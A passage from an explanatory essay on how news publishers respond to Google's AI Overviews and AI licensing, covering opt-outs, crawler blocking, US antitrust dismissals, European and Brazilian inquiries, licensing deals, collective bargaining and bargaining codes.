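Liu's data fit both readings, because both predict that sites stay. In *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews*, Cohen and Davies (2026) predicted in April that publishers wouldn't use an opt-out. They argued that sites cited in an Overview get more clicks than sites it leaves out, and that the real harm is Google keeping visitors on its own page, which an opt-out wouldn't change.

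For news publishers the second reading seems more likely. They spent more than a year asking regulators for a way out, which would be odd if they were content to be in Overviews. Some also had money at stake. In July, Tobitt reported that Google had threatened to exclude from its pilot AI deals any publishers that opted out. By September Google was paying about a hundred invited publishers when their work contributed to an AI answer, according to trade press reports that Liu cites. But these payments can't explain why thousands of smaller sites haven't opted out. Many of their owners may not have looked at the setting.

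Publishers may also have wanted the right to opt out mainly as a bargaining tool. They can now credibly threaten to withdraw because doing so no longer means losing search visits, at least if Google can't easily replace them. If so, the opt-out could raise licence fees even if no publisher uses it. The page-by-page control due in March 2027 will show whether publishers are willing to withdraw individual articles.

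### Blocking the crawlers of AI companies

There is some evidence that news outlets can lose readers by blocking AI companies' crawlers. About three-quarters of top publishers blocked them at various dates from mid-2023, and Zhao and Berman compared these publishers' traffic with that of outlets that hadn't blocked yet or never did. Weekly visits to large publishers fell by about 7% in the six weeks after blocking.

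Some of the lost visits could have come from the bots themselves. But a panel that records people's browsing at home shows a fall of about the same size, although the panel is too small for a precise estimate. The estimates for smaller publishers are also negative, but too imprecise to rely on. All the data in this comparison predate the launch of AI Overviews.

Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocking outlets less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. That effect would be surprisingly quick, because a block affects only future crawling and doesn't remove articles from a model already trained. Something else around the same time may have contributed.

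The effect of blocking also depends on the crawler. OpenAI has one for training and another for its search feature. Yu-Kai Lin's *Opting out of generative AI?* (2026), as Liu summarises it, found that news sites fell in traffic rankings when they blocked the search crawler but not when they blocked the training crawler. This is plausible because only the search crawler supports answers that link to current articles. A newspaper can probably refuse training with little harm, but it loses some readers if it refuses to appear in answers.

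### Why the American suits failed

Penske, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, and the education company Chegg sued Google under antitrust law in 2025. Judge Amit Mehta in Washington, who had found in 2024 that Google had a monopoly in search, dismissed both suits on 30 September 2026.

Penske and Chegg had made claims of tying and of reciprocal dealing, in which a firm does business only with those who give it something in return. Both claims require an agreement, and Mehta found none. The companies had alleged only that they expected Google to send them visitors if they made their pages available for free. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he wrote, as quoted by Rao (2026) in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*. According to a report in the Japanese trade outlet Media Innovation, 久遠 (2026), *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, he also found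 that the companies hadn't shown that Search and Overviews were separate products, and that their definition of the market Google was supposedly trying to monopolise was too vague. He didn't consider their claims under state law.

The finding on separate products may be the more vulnerable one. Google has argued that Overviews are an improvement to Search, and if the two are a single product, Google can't be tying one to the other. A site can now be in one without the other, but that doesn't settle the legal question, which usually depends on whether there is separate demand for each product. An appeals court will also mostly consider the complaints as the companies wrote them. Both companies have appealed.

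Mehta has refused publishers three times. In September 2025, in the remedies stage of the government's case against Google, he declined to order an opt-out because there was too little evidence to justify one. On 20 March 2026 he dismissed a suit by two small newspaper publishers, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, according to PPC Land's *Judge dismisses newspaper publishers antitrust case against Google*. The Courier-Herald's column on the dismissal, *Publishers lose Google case, for now*, quotes him as writing that Google's free use of articles "self-evidently benefits Google and harms online news sites". In the Penske and Chegg ruling he wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, but suggested that Congress or regulators might be better placed to help. The British regulator could act where he couldn't because its powers don't depend on proving an agreement.

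### The European and Brazilian inquiries

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation on 9 December 2025 into whether Google used publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately or giving them a real chance to refuse, and whether it gave itself access to material that rival AI developers can't get on similar terms. The European Publishers Council, a trade group, filed its own complaint in February 2026. The investigation was still open in the summer, according to *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank. Google's worldwide opt-out has since addressed part of the complaint, so the questions about payment and rivals may matter more now.

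In 2024, Brazil's competition authority, CADE, closed a case about Google and the news. Its economists had found that Google sent publishers more traffic than it took, and that there was too little evidence that snippets stopped people visiting news sites. CADE reopened the case in April 2026 and added AI Overviews to it. The earlier finding is a poor guide to the reopened case because an Overview answers far more questions than a snippet does.

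In 2024 France's competition authority penalised Google, partly because it had used publishers' articles in its chatbot Bard without telling them. Google had also given them no way to opt out without affecting how their work appeared in its other products.

### Who gets paid

Most licensing deals between publishers and AI companies are secret, and the few known sums vary widely. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, lists Meta's deal with News Corp, owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, as worth up to $50 million a year. OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million a year to the publisher of the *Times of India* and $3 million to the Indian Express Group. For comparison, $50 million is at most 2.5% of what the *New York Times* spent on its journalism in 2025.

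AI companies choose which publishers to pay. OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, according to a former Google employee whom the Reuters Institute interviewed. Google signs a few more, and Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces. An AI company needs only one outlet's report of an event, so it may as well pay the best-known outlet. This leaves out most local newspapers, and more than 30 American local publishers, with 400 titles between them, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft instead.

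### Bargaining together

Publishers can also refuse or sell as a group. Denmark has gone furthest, with almost its entire news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiating through one body, the DPCMO, founded in 2021. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the snippets in their results, though it still disagrees with Google about the price. It has no deal with OpenAI, which it sued in February 2026 for training on Danish articles. When the Reuters Institute described these efforts, no Danish outlet had signed with OpenAI separately, and the publishers had received no money from the company.

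The RSL Collective, an American non-profit with about 1,500 media members, plans to sell AI companies one licence to everything its members publish, though the licence was not yet active. SPUR, a coalition of more than 30 publishers founded by the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and others, sets technical standards and leaves its members free to make their own deals. That freedom makes SPUR easier to join, but also makes it easier for an AI company to sign one or two large members and ignore the rest. Speakers at a London publishing event in July worried about this, and one cited reports that OpenAI wanted to "pick off the top two" in each market.

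Another approach is to pay publishers for each use. ProRata, a start-up with more than 200 partners, offers publishers an AI search box for their own sites. It estimates how much of each answer came from each publisher and shares out half the advertising revenue in proportion. Even a small paper could earn something whenever its article was useful. But the income depends on how many people use ProRata's search box, and the scheme brings in nothing from ChatGPT or Google.

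### Bargaining codes and the case against forced payment

Governments can also make platforms negotiate. Australia passed a bargaining code in 2021 under which, if a platform and a publisher can't agree on a price, an arbitrator picks one side's final offer. If the city newspaper asked for $2 million a year and Google offered $50,000, the arbitrator would have to choose one of those figures, so both sides have a reason to make moderate offers. Belgium, the Czech Republic, Greece and Italy have borrowed parts of this model to support the press publishers' right. The EU's highest court has upheld the Italian version, but only for uses of articles that the right covers, so a company would probably owe nothing for an AI answer that takes only facts. A code that doesn't depend on copyright could cover such answers.

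ICLE opposes using competition law to make AI companies pay. It argues that courts and lawmakers should first decide whether AI companies need publishers' permission, because otherwise regulators may give publishers a payment that copyright law has denied them. It also describes three situations in which publishers would lose readers but get little help from competition law: a new AI company with no market power writes the summaries, Google offers them only in a separate chatbot, or Google pays some publishers and ignores the others.

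The first two situations show that competition law can't solve the whole problem, since much of the lost traffic may go to companies that aren't dominant in any market. They are less relevant to Google's past conduct in search, where publishers had no workable way to refuse. ICLE is concerned about that conduct too, but mainly because Google can show its own AI answers to people who might have used a rival. Cohen and Davies call the harm to rival AI assistants a "red herring", since Google competes with those assistants through Gemini, and think regulators should protect publishers' traffic instead.

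Forced payment also has practical risks. A platform can drop the news rather than pay for it, as Meta did on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023. Research on Google's older news services found that publishers lost visits when Google stopped showing their articles or snippets. An AI company could respond to a payment code by leaving newspapers out of its answers, and the city newspaper would then lose its mentions there as well as readers.

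A fair price is also hard to define. If it is what Google would pay in free bargaining, it may be close to nothing for a local paper whose facts are available elsewhere. An arbitrator could set a higher price because the reporting is valuable to the town, but AI companies would then be subsidizing journalism. A government could pay such a subsidy openly from taxes, though many newspapers would be uneasy about depending on the officials they report on.
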